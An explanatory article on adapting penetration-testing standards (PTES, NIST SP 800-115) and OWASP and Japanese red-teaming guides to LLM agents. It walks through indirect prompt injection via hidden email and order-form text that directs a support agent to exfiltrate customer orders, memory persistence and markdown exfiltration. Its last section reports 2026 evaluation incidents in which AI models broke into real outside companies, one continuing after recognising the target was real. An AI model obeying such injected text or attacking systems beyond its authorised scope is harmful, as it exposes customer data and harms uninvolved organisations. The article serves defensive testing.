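# Adapting penetration-testing standards (PTES and NIST SP 800-115) to LLM agent systems

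## The two standards and the LLM agent as a target

A penetration test is a time-limited attack on a defined system, authorised in advance by the system's owner, to find and prove weaknesses. The testers use the methods a real intruder would use, then report how they got in and what the owner should fix. Two of the best-known written procedures for this work are Special Publication 800-115 of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), from 2008, and the Penetration Testing Execution Standard (PTES), which a group of practitioners first released in 2011. Both were written for testing networks, hosts and applications.

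Some organisations now run LLM agents, systems in which a large language model (LLM) chooses actions and carries them out through tools such as a mail account or a database. Their owners have the same reason as other system owners to find out whether a stranger can break in. It is less clear how much of the older procedure a tester can keep, and the answer differs from phase to phase.

### Test, scan and red-team exercise

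*Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (NIST SP 800-115; Scarfone, Souppaya et al., 2008) defines penetration testing as security testing in which assessors imitate real attacks to find ways around a system's protections. According to the guide, most tests look for combinations of flaws, because two minor flaws together can give an attacker more access than either would alone.

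A vulnerability scan stops earlier than a penetration test. The scanning program lists the services running on a machine, compares them with a database of known flaws and prints the matches. A match means only that a flaw may be there, and scanners raise many false alarms. A penetration tester tries to use the suspected flaw. If the attempt works, the owner has proof of the flaw and some idea of how much damage an intruder could have done.

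Sellers of security services have often blurred the distinction between a scan and a penetration test, and PTES grew out of a complaint about this practice. Chris Nickerson, a consultant and one of the founders of PTES, said in an interview for Infosec Institute's *Standards for Penetration Testing* that he had seen hundreds of "penetration test" reports that were only a scan.

In a red-team exercise, the team plays a particular kind of adversary, usually without warning the defenders, to test whether the organisation's staff notice and how they respond. The nearest equivalent in SP 800-115 is covert testing, which senior management approves without the IT staff's knowledge. Covert testers try to show what harm an adversary could do. Scarfone and colleagues note that they normally get in through the most rudimentary weakness they find and leave many others undiscovered, so a covert test does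 not suit an organisation that wants a full list of its flaws. PTES's *Intelligence Gathering* describes three levels of effort, the lowest for a company that only has to satisfy a compliance rule and the highest for one that expects attackers with the resources of a state. It places red teaming at the highest level.

"AI red teaming" is a looser term for adversarial testing of an AI system. Depending on who uses the term, the tester may look for security flaws, harmful output or both. A client who buys an "AI red team" may therefore get a set of prompts that test for harmful output, but no attempt to break into the database behind the model.

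### NIST SP 800-115

Karen Scarfone and Murugiah Souppaya of NIST wrote SP 800-115 with Amanda Cody and Angela Orebaugh of Booz Allen Hamilton. NIST published it in September 2008 to replace SP 800-42, *Guideline on Network Security Testing* (October 2003). It is intended for federal agencies, but anyone else may use it voluntarily. Penetration testing takes up only part of one chapter in the 80-page guide. The rest deals with log review, password cracking, wireless scanning and other ways of examining a system.

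NIST SP 800-115 contains two sets of phases that are easy to confuse. Security assessments of every kind have three phases: planning, execution and post-execution. Radack's *Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, a NIST bulletin that announced the publication, summarises these three. A penetration test has four phases: planning, discovery, attack and reporting.

During planning, before any testing begins, the testers and the owner agree on the rules and goals and record management's approval in writing. The main product is the rules of engagement, a document that limits the test by specifying its targets, methods, times, contacts and conditions for stopping. An appendix to the guide provides a template.

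Discovery has two parts. First, the testers find out which machines respond, which network ports are open, which software versions are running, and who works at the organisation. They may search the organisation's rubbish for this information. Then, in vulnerability analysis, they compare their findings with databases of known flaws and with their own experience. A scanner makes the comparison much faster than a person, but a person can spot new or obscure flaws that no database lists.

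In the attack phase, the tester tries to exploit a suspected weakness. If the attempt succeeds, the weakness is verified, and the tester identifies which safeguard would have stopped the attack. If exploitation proves impossible, the tester moves on to another weakness. A first success often gives less than full control, so the tester next tries to raise privileges, for instance from an ordinary user's rights to an administrator's. The tester then establishes what information an intruder could read, change or delete with that access, and may install further tools to reach other machines.

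What the tester learns during the attack phase leads back to discovery. For example, a tester who has taken over a web server may see an internal database machine that no scan from the internet could have found. The tester then has to scan and analyse again from the new position before attacking again. NIST SP 800-115 shows this as a loop between the two phases, and it is the part of the procedure that most clearly distinguishes a penetration test from a checklist.

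Reporting runs alongside the other three phases. The testers write the plan at the start, keep logs and brief the owner while they work, and finish with a report that describes each weakness, rates its risk and explains how to reduce it.

A footnote in the guide presents this division into four phases as one of many acceptable examples. That leaves plenty of room for adaptation, which OWASP, a software security foundation, used in its October 2026 manual, with eight phases for AI systems. The technical content is harder to adapt. Scarfone and colleagues sort the weaknesses that testers usually exploit into eight categories. Six are faults in an operating system or in the way a program handles memory and files: kernel flaws, buffer overflows, misused symbolic links, misused file descriptors, race conditions and wrong file permissions. Testers of agents will immediately recognise the other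 two, careless configuration and failure to check input.

### PTES

PTES's *FAQ* dates the standard's origin to early 2009, when some of the founders discussed whether penetration testing had any value to the industry. Nickerson told Infosec Institute that he sent out the call to action in November 2010, after reading yet another worthless report. He also said the founders had been talking about a standard for years, so the discussions may have begun by 2009 and the work in 2010. About six people started the project, almost twenty came to the first in-person meeting, and Nickerson later counted more than fifty participants. They worked for consultancies, security vendors and financial institutions. The group announced an alpha version on 30 September 2011 at DerbyCon, in a session listed as *The Penetration Testing Execution Standard (PTES) Panel* (2011).

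PTES was meant to give buyers and sellers of penetration tests a common language, so that a company ordering a test could demand a known minimum of work and the testing firm would know what that minimum was. Rapid7's *Metasploit and PTES*, a short note from the company behind the Metasploit exploit toolkit, describes PTES as a push by testers "fed up with the lack of guidance" and points to a document in which a contributor matched Metasploit's modules to the standard.

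*The Penetration Testing Execution Standard* has seven main sections, which are also the phases of a test:

1. *Pre-engagement Interactions*: the tester and the customer agree on what is in scope, who owns it, when the work starts and ends, and who else has to give permission.
2. *Intelligence Gathering*: the testers collect information about the organisation, from automated searches up to a close study of its business relationships.
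3. *Threat Modeling*: the testers identify what is worth attacking and which groups would have both the motive and the means to attack it.
4. *Vulnerability Analysis*: the testers look for flaws they could use and draw up a list of high-value targets.
5. *Exploitation*: the testers get past the security restrictions and gain access, preferably with one well-prepared strike.
6. *Post Exploitation*: the testers work out what the compromised machine is worth to an attacker and keep a way back into it, as far as the rules of engagement allow.
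7. *Reporting*: the testers write up the whole process, once for executives and once for technical staff.

For the last phase, the course provider FutureLearn lists what the technical version should hold: scope, information, attack path, impact and suggestions for repair.

Most of this lines up with SP 800-115.

| SP 800-115 | PTES | What the testers do |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Pre-engagement Interactions | Agree scope, rules and permission |
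| Discovery, first part | Intelligence Gathering | Collect information and scan |
| No separate phase; planning takes in the threats of interest | Threat Modeling | Decide which assets and attackers matter |
| Discovery, second part | Vulnerability Analysis | Match findings to possible flaws |
| Attack: first access | Exploitation | Prove a flaw by using it |
| Attack: higher privileges, further tools, return to discovery | Post Exploitation | Measure and extend the access |
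| Reporting, throughout the test | Reporting, as the last phase | Record, rate and recommend |

The two standards differ most in threat modelling. PTES requires it in every test and calls for the final report to refer back to it, so that a finding's risk score reflects what the client stands to lose. One of its examples is a customer-management application whose database server also holds staff records. A tester who looks only at the application misses the staff records and the attackers who are interested in them rather than in customer data. The example applies easily to an agent with access to several data stores.

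Nickerson told Infosec Institute that the older SP 800-115 gives some method but very little "how", and that its language is vague. In the same article, Tim Grance of NIST, whom Scarfone and colleagues thank for his part in the guide, replied that PTES's aims were laudable and that testers should combine NIST's guidelines with good private-sector work. Rob Havelt of the security firm Trustwave, who had contributed to PTES, worried that it could become too rigid. He said that if it ever turned into a checklist that everyone had to follow, he would give talks on why tests based on it were useless. His worry applies to agent testing too, because a fixed list of attack phrases is the easiest test to sell.

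### Where the two documents stand today

As far as NIST's own site shows, SP 800-115 has no successor. The publication page for the guide by Scarfone and colleagues, in a copy of 1 May 2026, gives its date as September 2008 and lists no replacement. NIST's *News & Updates* has no entry on it between 25 June and 22 October 2026. In those months NIST issued draft revisions of its guides to operational technology and storage security, finished revising its guide to system plans, and asked for comments on a new document about the security of AI data centres. The 2008 text therefore remains current after eighteen years, although its appendix on bootable CDs is much more dated than its advice on planning.

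The status of PTES is less clear. The readable copy on Read the Docs opens with a notice that it is an unofficial fork, and its *Media* page has a 2016 copyright line. The same copy is labelled version 1.0 and includes a promise of version 2.0 soon, with graded levels of intensity for each part of a test. Buyers and testers who cite PTES in a contract would do well to name the copy they mean.

### What an LLM agent consists of

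A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when a developer connects it to a program that acts on its output. For example, an online furniture shop might run a support agent that reads a shared mailbox, queries the customer database, sends mail and keeps notes for later. Staff would give it tasks in a chat window.

An employee types a request to clear the overnight queue. The program assembles the context, which is all the text the model will read before its next output. The context begins with the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, which set the agent's role and the tone of its replies and forbid it to give one customer's data to another. The program then adds notes from the agent's memory, which is stored text that the agent reads again in later sessions, such as a note that a certain customer can only take deliveries on Fridays. The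 employee's request goes last.

The model reads this and produces a tool call, which is short structured text that names a function and the values to pass to it. The program runs the function, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. The support agent has four tools: read a message, query the database, send a message and save a note. Its first call returns a complaint about a broken chair, and its second fetches the order from the database. Before the model's next output, a retrieval step searches the shop's policy documents and adds the paragraph on returns to the context. The model then drafts a reply and calls the function that sends it. It might also save a note.

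The program does all of this with the shop's credentials, the accounts and keys that give it access to the mailbox and the database. The model only writes requests, and ordinary code carries them out. The shop has given the agent one database account that can read every customer's record, because nobody knows in advance who will write in. The agent's blast radius, meaning the data and systems an attacker could reach through it, is therefore the entire customer table, even though each message requires only one row.

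A tester has to examine both what could lead the model to write a harmful request and what the surrounding code permits once it has. Classic testing skills cover the second part well, but neither PTES nor NIST SP 800-115 has a chapter on the first.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions. In the direct form, the attacker types the text into the agent's input. For example, an employee of the furniture shop might tell the agent in the chat window to forget its rules and list the home addresses of all customers.

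Indirect injection arrives in content that the agent reads while doing something else. Suppose an outsider emails the support mailbox about a late delivery. Further down, perhaps in white text on a white background, the message asks the assistant to look up the last fifty orders for an audit and email them to an address the outsider controls. The employee who asked the assistant to clear the queue never sees this paragraph, but the whole message is now in the model's context. If the model treats the paragraph as a task, it will write a database query and then an email, and the program will carry out both. The outsider needs only the support address from the shop's website, not a password or a flaw in the code. Indirect injection that makes an agent carry out an attacker's task is called agent hijacking.

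The name "prompt injection" recalls SQL injection, which Scarfone and colleagues classify as a failure to check input. An attacker enters database commands into a web form, and an application that doesn't check the input passes them to the database, which runs them. Programmers can reliably prevent this by sending the command and the user's value to the database separately, so that the database never reads the value as a command.

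No one has an equally clean fix for language models. Instructions, mail and search results reach the model as one sequence of text. Developers mark where each piece begins and ends, and model makers train their models to give the system prompt more weight than a stranger's mail. Both measures make hijacking less likely, but neither is a barrier like the one a database has, because the model must read a message to answer it, and it also takes in instructions by reading. Developers can keep untrusted text away from the model that picks the actions, which is safer, but a support agent is much less useful if its actions cannot depend on what customers write.

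### Four assumptions that an agent upsets

The procedure in both standards depends on some properties of the target that hardly needed stating when it was a server.

One assumption in both standards is that the same input gives the same result. In SP 800-115, a single success verifies a weakness, and a tester who finds an attack impossible goes on to the next. PTES explains that exploits are specific to versions because memory addresses shift between releases, and that a tester who rebuilds the target in a laboratory can expect an exploit that works there to work on the real system. A language model gives each possible next word or word fragment a probability, and the program normally draws from these at random. The same hostile email may therefore hijack a support agent on one attempt and fail on the next, so testers of agents count attempts and report a success rate. Reducing the randomness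 only partly helps, because a new date or a new note in memory still changes the context. Servers can also behave unpredictably, since race conditions depend on timing and operating systems randomise memory addresses to make exploits miss, but these are special cases and a tester can usually explain the failure.

The standards also assume that code and data are separate, and prompt injection is possible because an LLM agent does not separate them. This affects vulnerability analysis in the discovery phase, where testers compare software versions with a list of published flaws that may have patches. A tester can still do this for the mail server and the database behind the support agent. But the agent's tendency to follow instructions in what it reads is not tied to a version number, and the shop cannot fix it by installing an update.

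Both standards also assume a stable target. NIST SP 800-115 calls an assessment a snapshot of security at one point in time, suggests waiting if a major upgrade is about to happen, and says that one penetration test a year may be enough, given the cost and the risk. The furniture shop rents its model from a provider who may replace it in any week, and its policy documents change too. The agent's memory also changes during the test, which is more awkward for the tester. The first hostile email may leave a note in memory, so that the second is handled by a slightly different agent. Network testers also alter their targets, by installing tools for example, but they know what they installed and can remove it. Someone testing the support agent has to save a copy of its memory beforehand and restore it between attempts, or earlier attempts may affect the results of later ones.

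The last assumption is that the target does nothing on its own. A network tester stays within scope by controlling where the attacks go. PTES tells testers to collect the addresses in scope and confirm that the customer owns them, so that they don't break into someone else's machine, such as a hospital's. NIST SP 800-115 adds that a test can stop at the point where one more action would do damage. Both precautions depend on the tester taking every action. With the support agent, the tester sends one mail and the agent decides what follows. It may write to a real customer before the tester has seen any output. The tester therefore has to build the stopping point into the set-up, for instance with a mail function that delivers only to test accounts.

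The older standards already cover one target that breaks all four assumptions, the employee. People respond differently from one day to the next, receive instructions and information in the same email, grow wary after a first attempt, and act without waiting for the tester. NIST SP 800-115 treats social engineering as a separate technique and asks for a report on the tactics that failed as well as those that worked. PTES requires the customer to approve every pretext in writing before it is used. These rules were written with phishing in mind, but they suit a support agent's mailbox better than the rules for scanning ports do. Agents still differ from employees in some ways. A deceived employee might forward one file, while a hijacked agent could go through the whole customer table in minutes. The tester can also restore an agent to its earlier state and send it the same email three hundred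 times, which isn't possible with an employee.

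## The OWASP manual of October 2026: classic phases rewritten for AI systems

OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026) divides an attack on an AI system into eight phases, most of which a network tester would recognise. OWASP published it on 20 October, after a public comment period that was under way by 1 July. It covers models, applications, interfaces that take images or sound, and agents.

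OWASP's summary lists the phases with little further detail. NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual and has one of its own attack techniques in the appendix, describes them at greater length. Its description is based on the draft, so details may have changed by October, but both accounts give the same eight phases in the same order.

According to NeuralTrust, the manual links its method to four frameworks. Two are OWASP top-ten risk lists, one for LLM applications and one for agents. The others are MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems, and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. NeuralTrust does not list PTES or SP 800-115 among them. The matches in the table below come from comparing the phases, and OWASP may not have had either standard in mind.

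### The eight phases

| Phase | What the tester does | Nearest match in the older standards | What is new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Planning and scoping | Sets objectives, assembles a team and agrees rules of engagement | Planning (SP 800-115); Pre-engagement Interactions (PTES) | A wider mix of skills in the team |
| 2. Reconnaissance and fingerprinting | Collects information on the system's design, behaviour and defences | Discovery, first part; Intelligence Gathering | Refusals as clues to the model family |
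| 3. Surface mapping | Charts every point where someone can reach or influence the system, with its trust boundaries, data flows and guardrails | Discovery, second part; Threat Modeling and Vulnerability Analysis | Catalogues of AI threats, which the tester lays over the map |
| 4. Exploitation | Tries prompt injection, jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its safety rules), poisoned data, model extraction (copying a model from its answers) and attacks hidden in images, sound or code | Attack; Exploitation | Most of the techniques, and their grouping by the harm they aim at |
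| 5. Persistence and escalation | Tests whether a compromise outlasts the session and whether the system will take restricted actions | Attack: higher privileges; Post Exploitation | Footholds in the agent's memory or tools |
| 6. Post-exploitation and impact | Measures the exposed data, the blast radius and the severity | Post Exploitation | Little, except that the tester follows tools and data sources as well as network links |
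| 7. Evaluation and reporting | Scores the results and writes them up for executives, engineers and compliance staff | Reporting | Success rates that the owner can compare after a model update |
| 8. Post-engagement and remediation | Turns each confirmed exploit into a detection rule and a repeatable test | Post-execution (SP 800-115); repair advice in the PTES report | The attack joins the owner's own test suite |

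Reconnaissance has changed the least. On a network, a tester can often identify a machine's operating system from small differences in how it responds. According to NeuralTrust, the manual gives the example of inferring the model family from how a system refuses an unsafe request. A tester who knows the family can start with attacks that have worked on that family before.

Surface mapping has changed much more, because the tester cannot look up a model's weaknesses by version number. Instead, the tester builds the test plan by asking whether general threats, such as prompt injection or memory poisoning, could occur at each entry point.

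This method covers techniques thoroughly, but a tester can't learn from a catalogue of techniques which attackers would care about this particular system or what they would want from it. PTES covers those questions in its threat-modelling phase, so a tester who uses the OWASP manual should probably keep that phase. A tester who only works down a top-ten list will end up with the kind of checklist that Rob Havelt warned about.

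The manual also separates testing whether access lasts from assessing how valuable that access is, two tasks that PTES combines under Post Exploitation. The separation makes sense for agents. A chat session's context is normally lost when the session ends, so an attack can succeed completely and leave nothing behind. Another attack might achieve little at first but leave a note in memory that affects every later session.

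SP 800-115 has a loop from the attack phase back to discovery, but neither account of the manual mentions one. A team that uses the eight phases should add it. For example, a hijacked agent may return an error message that names a tool or database table the tester didn't know about. The tester can then add it to the map and plan new attacks.

### The phases at the furniture shop

In the planning phase for the support agent, the tester and the shop agree on a test mailbox, a set of invented customers and a person who can switch the agent off. The team includes someone who knows how the shop handles orders, because an outsider may not notice when a reply breaks the shop's rules.

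For reconnaissance, the tester writes to the shop as an ordinary customer. The tester asks a few polite questions to learn whether the agent quotes the policy documents, whether it remembers an earlier exchange and how it words a refusal.

The tester then maps every place where an outsider's text can enter the agent's context. The mailbox is the obvious one, but customers can also type delivery instructions into the order form, and the agent reads these when it fetches the order from the database. The shop may filter incoming mail but not delivery instructions, because the programmer who built the form expected only van drivers to read them. The tester marks both routes as untrusted and records the defences on each.

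During exploitation, the tester puts the hostile request for the last fifty orders into an email and later into the delivery instructions, and tries each version many times. If the delivery instructions work, the tester tests persistence by using the same route to make the agent save a note, then opening a new session and checking whether the note still changes what the agent does. The agent's account can already read every customer's record, so there is little to escalate in the database. The tester can still check whether the agent will send one customer's data to another, which its system prompt forbids.

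The proof used fifty invented orders, but the impact assessment must cover the entire customer table because the same query could have fetched all of it. The report gives the number of attempts and successes for each route.

In the last phase, the shop adds the hostile text to the tests that run automatically whenever somebody edits the system prompt or the provider replaces the model. The staff who watch for intrusions also get a rule to raise an alarm if the agent fetches several customers' records while answering one message. The alarm will probably stay useful longer than the test, because passing the test shows only that the old wording no longer works, and an attacker can write a new one.

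### Ordering the work by phase or by layer

OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025), which came out in January 2025, had arranged much of the same work differently. OWASP acknowledged the classic phases there and described AI red teaming as building on them, from reconnaissance and initial access to persistence and cleanup. The plan of work, however, follows the parts of the system. OWASP calls these parts "phases" too, which is confusing, so "layers" is a better word for them here:

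- **Model:** the testers examine the model in isolation. They look for bias and toxic output, try jailbreaks, and check where the model came from and whether anyone could have tampered with its training data.
- **Implementation:** they try to get past the guardrails around the model, such as rules in the system prompt or a filter on its output, and to poison the documents it retrieves.
- **System:** they attack the other components, including the servers, the software supply chain and any place where the model's output could run as code.
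- **Runtime:** they look at the system in use, where employees may trust it too much, several AI components may interact badly and a business process may fail.

Each layer has a checklist, and the one for the model has nearly seventy items. OWASP presented the items as techniques to choose from. It described the guide as a primer, the first in a series of papers that would later cover practical procedures. The guide's reference list includes neither PTES nor SP 800-115.

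Ordering by layer makes it easier to decide who should repair what. OWASP gives the example of an image-markdown flaw, in which the model writes a link to an image on the attacker's server and hides private data in the URL. When the image loads on the user's screen, the data goes to the attacker. Developers can restrict what the model outputs and make the surrounding application remove suspicious URLs. A tester who works by layer can check each defence separately and see how far the application compensates for the model's weakness.

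The layered order also lets an owner test a model before anyone has built an application around it. Automated tools are most useful at this stage. Microsoft's PyRIT, for example, can send large numbers of hostile prompts to a model. OWASP warns that people still have to review the results, because the tools vary widely in how well they judge whether an attack succeeded.

The layered order is weak because real attacks cross the layers. In the furniture shop's case, the model follows instructions in a stranger's text, the application places that text in the context without a warning, and the database account has more access than it needs. Three teams with separate checklists could each report a moderate fault, but only a tester who follows the attack from the order form to the customer table would find that the faults together expose every customer's data.

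OWASP's guide includes an example of why testing only the model is not enough. At Black Hat USA 2024, researchers presented exploits against Microsoft Copilot. According to OWASP, these mostly exploited weak search permissions, rather than the model, to expose sensitive data. A team that tested only the model would probably have missed them.

Ordering tests by phase keeps the steps of such an attack together, but it has drawbacks. Testers tend to follow the route that works. If they reach the customer table through the delivery instructions on the second day, they may never test the supply chain or the training data. Phases also suit faults that need no attacker poorly. The 2025 guide counts the model itself as a possible adversary, so a test also covers harmful or misleading answers to innocent questions. A support agent that invents a refund policy would fail such a test, but the phases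 for escalating privileges and maintaining access don't apply to that failure.

The two orders are compatible. A team could run the engagement by phase and, at the end of surface mapping, check that each of the four layers has a planned test. The final report could then also record which layer each repair belongs to.

The runtime checklist in the 2025 guide ends with twelve further tasks for agents. OWASP took them from an *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide* that was still in progress; the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, published a guide of that name later in 2025. The tasks are organized by kind of failure rather than by layer or phase, but several fit easily into the manual's phases. Goal manipulation belongs under exploitation, memory manipulation under persistence, and blast radius under impact.

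"Agent untraceability" is harder to match to a classic phase. Elsewhere in the runtime checklist, OWASP asks testers to verify that the owner can trace an agent's action through every step back to the input that caused it. Investigators need this after any intrusion, but tracing is harder with an agent because the program may log a database query without logging the email that led to it. Testers can check traceability with little extra work by asking the owner's staff, after each successful attack, to find the cause from the logs alone.

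### Planning from possible losses

The two OWASP documents start from the system and the ways to attack it. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* puts more weight on deciding first what the owner could lose. Version 1.10, dated 31 March 2025, divides the work into three processes: planning and preparation (steps 1 to 5), attacks (steps 6 to 10), and reporting and improvement (steps 11 to 15). These are close to SP 800-115's planning, execution and post-execution phases and may draw on them, since the institute recommends SP 800-115 as a reference for conventional red teaming. It reasons that AI systems are a type of information system, so testing them extends the older practice.

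Before planning an attack, the team writes risk scenarios. In one of the institute's examples, a language model writes operating-system commands and another program executes them. The attack planner explains that a hostile prompt could make the model write any command. Data scientists and security staff judge whether this would work on the real system and how far the damage would spread. The managers responsible for the product and for business risk then estimate the cost, which could include lost sales, reputational damage and shareholder lawsuits. The team carries forward the scenarios that are most likely to succeed or would do the most harm.

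The attack scenarios come only after this, and they specify the environment, the access point and the combination of techniques. The attacks start with individual prompts and move on to the entire system. This sequence restores much of the purpose of threat modelling in PTES, and it involves people who know what a loss would cost. In a furniture shop, an hour with the person who handles customer complaints would help, and no committee is needed.

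The institute also has the team decide in advance how far to take each attack. The team can point out that an attack might be possible, collect evidence that it would probably work, or carry it out. Under SP 800-115's definition, a test that stops at the first level is closer to a vulnerability scan than to a penetration test, so buyers have reason to ask which level they are paying for.

How much testers can see depends on who built each component. They can normally do only black-box testing on a commercial model, without knowledge of its internals, and the provider may give them few logs. If the owner built the model or plug-in, testers can also read its code and settings. Since an agent usually combines both kinds of component, the Japan AI Safety Institute advises sorting the components first and choosing a method for each.

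The guide doesn't fully cover agents. It was written for systems with a language model as a component, and its March 2025 revision is based on tests of systems that retrieve documents. The guide warns that plug-ins with excessive privileges can cause significant damage, and that a model which writes database queries can pass an injection on to the database. But none of its fifteen steps covers persistence or escalation, so anyone testing an agent with memory has to add steps for both.

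The guide also conflicts with OWASP's advice on monitoring alerts. A test can flood the owner's monitoring systems, so the Japan AI Safety Institute suggests asking the owner to suppress some alerts during the test. OWASP's 2025 guide lists the owner's ability to detect and respond to attacks as something to test. A team cannot do both in the same run, but it could run most of the attacks with those alerts off, then repeat the successful ones with them on.

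### Common ground

In all of these procedures, testers agree on the scope, then do some form of threat analysis, then attack. OWASP's *AI security testing*, which belongs to a separate project called the AI Exchange, follows roughly the same order: objectives and scope, a study of the system, threats, attack scenarios, execution and risk assessment. A tester who knows PTES could follow any of them with little retraining in how to run a project.

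They also agree that the target is the whole system. The Japan AI Safety Institute points out that when a company rents a model, its own system around the model may be insecure even if the provider has tested the model well. The furniture shop cannot rely on its provider's safety tests, because the provider has never seen the shop's database account.

Unlike the older standards, these procedures expect testers to repeat attacks. The Japanese guide has the team set a success criterion and a number of attempts for each attack. OWASP's 2025 guide treats a single successful prompt injection as a possible vulnerability and calls for more attempts to see whether it recurs. For example, it suggests flagging a prompt that succeeds only after fifteen tries. The metrics that NeuralTrust lists for the 2026 manual, such as attack success rate, also assume many attempts. None of this gives buyers a standard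 number of attempts to write into a contract.

Finally, all three processes continue after the report. The Japan AI Safety Institute's last step is to follow up on the improvement plan and repeat the red teaming where necessary. The 2025 OWASP guide includes a retest after repairs, and in the 2026 manual, successful attacks become permanent tests.

Buyers of AI red teaming now struggle to judge vendors, which is much the same problem that led to PTES. Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder* (2026) summarises the criteria OWASP has written for them. Warning signs include a stock collection of jailbreaks passed off as original work, a promise of complete coverage, and tests that check only the model's output and ignore tool calls. For agents, OWASP expects vendors to test across sessions, since many agents store context from one to the next, and to have a person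 verify every severe finding. A vendor who pasted a thousand jailbreak prompts into the furniture shop's chat window would fail these criteria, because the test would miss the mailbox and the order form, through which the customers' data is exposed.

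## Scope and authorisation: the 2026 tests that reached outside companies

A penetration tester needs permission before the first scan, because testing without it can be a crime. Rolling Thunder Security, a training course whose notes summarise SP 800-115, gives the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act as an example of a law that even a well-meaning tester can break. The standards therefore require a good deal of paperwork before the attack begins. In 2026 several AI laboratories discovered that their models had broken into organisations that had no part in the tests. Some of the precautions the laboratories had missed were long established.

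### What the standards require before a test

PTES separates scope (what the testers may attack) from the rules of engagement (how they may attack it) and recommends a separate meeting for each. The scope is a list of IP addresses, network ranges or domain names. Some customers prefer to give only the company's name and let the testers find the targets, as an intruder would. PTES accepts that this is more realistic but gives priority to the legal risk. NIST SP 800-115 advises testers to check public addresses against domain registration records to confirm that the organisation controls them.

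Parts of the target often belong to someone other than the client. A client cannot give permission on behalf of its suppliers, so PTES also requires testers to have the hosting company's consent. A cloud provider may keep several customers' data on the same physical equipment, so it should acknowledge the test and name a security contact whom the testers can call if they find a flaw that affects other customers. The tester must also check the law in every country where the servers are located, and PTES warns testers not to leave this to their firm's lawyers.

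The contract fixes the start and end dates, and any extra work needs a new signed statement. PTES suggests adding 20% to the estimated time, since a network failure or a serious finding can delay the work for days. The customer also decides in advance what the testers should do once inside a machine, such as whether they may try for administrator rights or attack stored passwords.

PTES has separate headings for emergency contacts and lines of communication. The notes by Rolling Thunder Security list when to use them: after a critical flaw is found, after the test causes an outage, and when there are signs that a real intruder is already in the system. The last is easy to forget during a test, when everyone expects strange activity.

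The parties must also choose whether to test the live system or a copy. Scarfone and colleagues recommend considering a copy with invented data if the test could expose sensitive personal information. They warn that copies usually differ from the live system in some way, so testers can miss real flaws.

### Anthropic's disclosure of 30 July

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for open-source models and datasets. Two days later Anthropic began searching the records of its own cybersecurity evaluations for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the review covered 141,006 runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. In six of them the model had gained unauthorised access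 to an outside organisation's live systems. Four of the six runs involved the same organisation, so three organisations were affected.

The runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must break into another machine on a fictional network and fetch a hidden piece of text. Irregular, a company that works with Anthropic on evaluations, provided the environment. In the prompt, Anthropic told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, and set no limits on where it could look for the text. The machines did have internet access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, and neither knew.

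In the most serious incident, Irregular had given the fictional target company a name that happened to match a real company's domain. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company online and attacked it instead. It extracted credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data.

Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a harmful package to PyPI, the public registry for Python programs, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware, and the model used credentials from the scanner to get further into that company's infrastructure. In the remaining incident, an unreleased research model could not reach its assigned target. It scanned roughly 9,000 others and broke into one company's application.

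The earliest of these runs took place in April. Anthropic started its review on 23 July and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. It had identified the three incidents by 24 July, and it notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. When it published its account on 30 July, it had managed to reach two of the three organisations, neither of which had noticed the intrusion.

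According to Anthropic, it would have helped to check every route to the internet carefully before the runs and to monitor the logs live, and both companies could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. Spot checks would probably have failed, because someone who opened 1,000 of the 141,006 transcripts at random would have had about a 4% chance of finding one of the six. Trying to reach an outside website from each test machine takes much less work than reading transcripts, and it can find the problem before any damage is done. A search of the domain register would also have shown that the fictional company's name was taken.

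It is less clear how much a better prompt would have helped. Anthropic thinks it likely that Claude would have stayed off the internet if the prompt had clearly explained which systems were in scope. But in all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 recognised in its written reasoning that the company was real and still continued the attack. In two of those runs, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be unacceptable, but then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems' clocks showed the year 2026. Only the research model stopped once it had evidence that its target was real, and by then it had already broken in. A clear scope might have prevented the first wrong step, but a rule that depends on the model knowing whether it is on the real internet fails when the model wrongly concludes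 that it is in a simulation.

Anthropic sees the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning the models' training to act as their developer intends. The open internet connection and the false statement in the prompt support this view, but Opus 4.7's behaviour counts against it. Anthropic also warns that the three incidents are not a controlled comparison between models. It was discussing an independent review with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

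### Other laboratories and late notice

Between July and October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases of agents taking unauthorised actions during training or evaluation, according to *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar opinion article by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga. About half reached an outside party. The author's own tally of all incidents is over 80. Mitiga has a commercial interest in the subject, and the count mixes break-ins with milder events, so it is a poor measure of how often a test goes wrong.

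The article reports that Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model was involved in a breach in May, which puts the confirmation at around September. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after one of its agents breached a system there. Anthropic sent notices three days after identifying its incidents, but by then the victims of the April incidents had waited about three months.

In an ordinary penetration test, the owner of the target knows about the test and can call the tester when something breaks. The companies in these cases had no reason to suspect a test and no contact for the testers. A plan for an agent test should therefore set a deadline for notifying any outsiders the agent reaches by mistake. One day seems reasonable, even if the testers don't yet understand the cause.

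### What follows for a deployed agent

In Anthropic's exercises the agent was the attacker. The company ran the models without the classifiers and monitoring that normally prevent misuse, because it wanted to measure their offensive ability. The furniture shop's tester wants to know whether a stranger can turn the support agent against the shop. That agent has not been told to break into anything, and it runs with the provider's usual safeguards on. The six runs are therefore almost no evidence of how likely the support agent is to attack another company.

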